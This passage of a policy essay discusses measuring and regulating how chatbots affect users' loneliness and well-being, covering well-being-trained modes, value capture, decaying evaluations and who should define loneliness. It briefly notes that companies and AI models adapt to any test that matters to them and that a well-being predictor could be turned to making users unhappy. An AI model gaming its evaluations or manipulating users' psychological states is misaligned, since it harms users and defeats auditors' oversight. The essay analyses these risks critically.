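To keep loneliness out of the objective this way, the company also has to estimate how lonely the user would have been after the default reply and how loneliness affects use, which means measuring or simulating loneliness. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states are hard to observe and that deciding which states are delicate is an ethical choice. A ban on measuring loneliness could therefore prevent companies from using one of the few technical protections against exploiting it.

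An outsider would find it hard to check whether a company had drawn the diagram honestly. The company could treat trust as an ordinary result of good service and leave that path open. An independent audit could reveal the side effects, but not the diagram.

### The case for training on well-being

All of these rules treat optimization of human states mainly as a danger. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that AI companies should do more of it. It proposes that every provider offer at least one mode that any user can choose, trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval.

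Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot to interpret ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer each time, but repeating it for weeks delays an honest look at the relationship. Rating each reply separately won't reveal this problem. Companies could detect it by asking consenting users, days or weeks later, whether they regret a decision or have made progress toward a goal. Anderson and colleagues would use these follow-ups first for evaluation and, "where validated", for training.

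They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Judge single replies by features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view.
2. Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and reward replies that improve the prediction.
3. Compare whole conversations by their eventual outcomes, such as how much regret people report.

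The predictive model would resemble the reward model for belief change, and a company could also use it to make users unhappy if that were more profitable.

Anderson and colleagues answer privacy objections by arguing that companies already optimize for engagement, and that no one checks how this affects people's lives in the long run. To limit paternalism, they would let users choose whether the chatbot simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. The chatbot would have to explain why it disagreed, and users could always overrule it.

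The case for letting systems optimize well-being is strong, because a ban would leave only systems that optimize minutes of use and approval. The proposal also includes consent and a gradual start. But people who choose a challenging mode may not be those who need it most. In the experiment where people tried three unlabeled chatbots, most preferred the agreeable one.

To meet the "where validated" condition, companies would also need to validate a follow-up question again after training begins, because it may then stop predicting well-being. A regulator could allow the well-being mode on the condition that companies do this, and require them to remove from the audit any question used in training.

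### Measures that are incomplete and measures that wear out

C. Thi Nguyen's *The Limits of Data* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that any follow-up question will be good enough. Data is useful because strangers can collect, combine and understand it, but people have to remove whatever depends on context to make this possible. For example, a philosophy teacher's comments on an essay can take into account what the student was trying to do. A university can average thousands of letter grades because they leave that information out.

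A loneliness score has the same limitation. A woman widowed after fifty years of marriage and a student in a new city might both score 24 but need quite different things. A chatbot trained to lower the score would learn whatever works on average across such people.

Nguyen also warns of *value capture*, in which people adopt an institution's metric as their own goal, as when journalists pursue clicks instead of important news. Someone who gets a loneliness score from an app every evening might start choosing friends by how they affect the score. Consent does not prevent this, since a person can freely choose a well-being mode and still gradually accept its definition of well-being.

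In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) call measurement "inherently unstable" as a basis for oversight, because companies and AI models adapt to any test that matters to them. They compare this to the Hubble telescope, whose mirror was misshapen by about two microns. The instruments used to check the mirror were faulty, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

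Under these proposals, every major evaluation would expire on a set date unless someone showed that it still worked. Several evaluators with different incentives would judge the same system, and a separate body would check the evaluations themselves. When a measure failed, that body would study how it failed before replacing it. For example, if loneliness scores fell while users' friends reported seeing them less, the auditor should suspect that the questionnaire is faulty before crediting the company with an improvement.

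A questionnaire is incomplete from the day it appears, whereas this kind of decay begins when someone has a reason to influence the answers. Replacing the questionnaire helps against decay, but the new one leaves out just as much context. Nguyen recommends asking who created a data set and whose interests it serves, and balancing numbers with the judgment of people who know the situation. An auditor could interview a few dozen users each year as well as surveying thousands. The interviews would be too few to detect a small change, but they might reveal a kind of harm that no survey question covers.

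Replacing measures also interrupts the record, because a new questionnaire's results cannot simply be added to the old one's. The auditor could link the two by using both for a year. If each went to a separate sample, the number of answers needed for a yearly comparison would double from 12,800 to 25,600.

### Who should define loneliness

An official audit needs a definition of what it measures, and the choice of definition can decide the result. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night might truthfully answer "never" to the item "I lack companionship". Whether a chatbot counts as companionship is partly a moral question, and a chatbot company would have an interest in the answer.

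Several philosophers think such choices should follow the values of the people affected. Anna Alexandrova points to a poll in which the UK's Office for National Statistics asked citizens what mattered to them before it chose measures of well-being. Alexandrova and Mark Fabian went further by working with a British charity's employees and beneficiaries to define well-being and choose the questions. Andrew Schroeder would instead rely on the values of the whole democratic public, because measures tailored to particular groups could undermine trust in science.

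In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) argues that this approach assumes, without evidence, that good measurement can be reached in many different ways. The paper's counterexample is earthquake size. Early scales ranked earthquakes by what people felt and what collapsed, and citizens helped collect the reports. These rankings were useful for deciding where to build, but the steps between levels had no consistent size. Charles Richter's magnitude scale of 1935 and its successors solved this by giving each earthquake a single number, which now reflects what happened at its source. Seismologists succeeded by setting aside what residents cared about, but the new numbers were of little use for mapping local danger, so researchers later revived the older kind of scale for that purpose.

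If loneliness is similar, the public must choose between a precise measure and one that reflects its concerns. But Ohnesorge also doubts that anyone has yet measured well-being or mental health in this strict sense. No one has shown that a rise from 10 to 12 on a loneliness scale reflects the same increase in loneliness as a rise from 26 to 28. So listening to the people affected may lose little precision for now. An auditor interested in harm is also more like a resident who wants to know which houses will fall than a physicist studying the source of an earthquake.

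The auditor can avoid part of the problem by publishing the average score alongside the share of users who answer "always" to each question, since these shares do not assume equal steps between the answer options. Users and the wider public could decide which questions matter and whether a chatbot counts as company, while researchers test whether people understand the questions and answer them consistently. The company should have no vote in either process.

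A company that runs a chatbot would probably prefer an official measure of trust that counts high trust as success, but users would benefit more from a measure of how often they act on the chatbot's mistakes.
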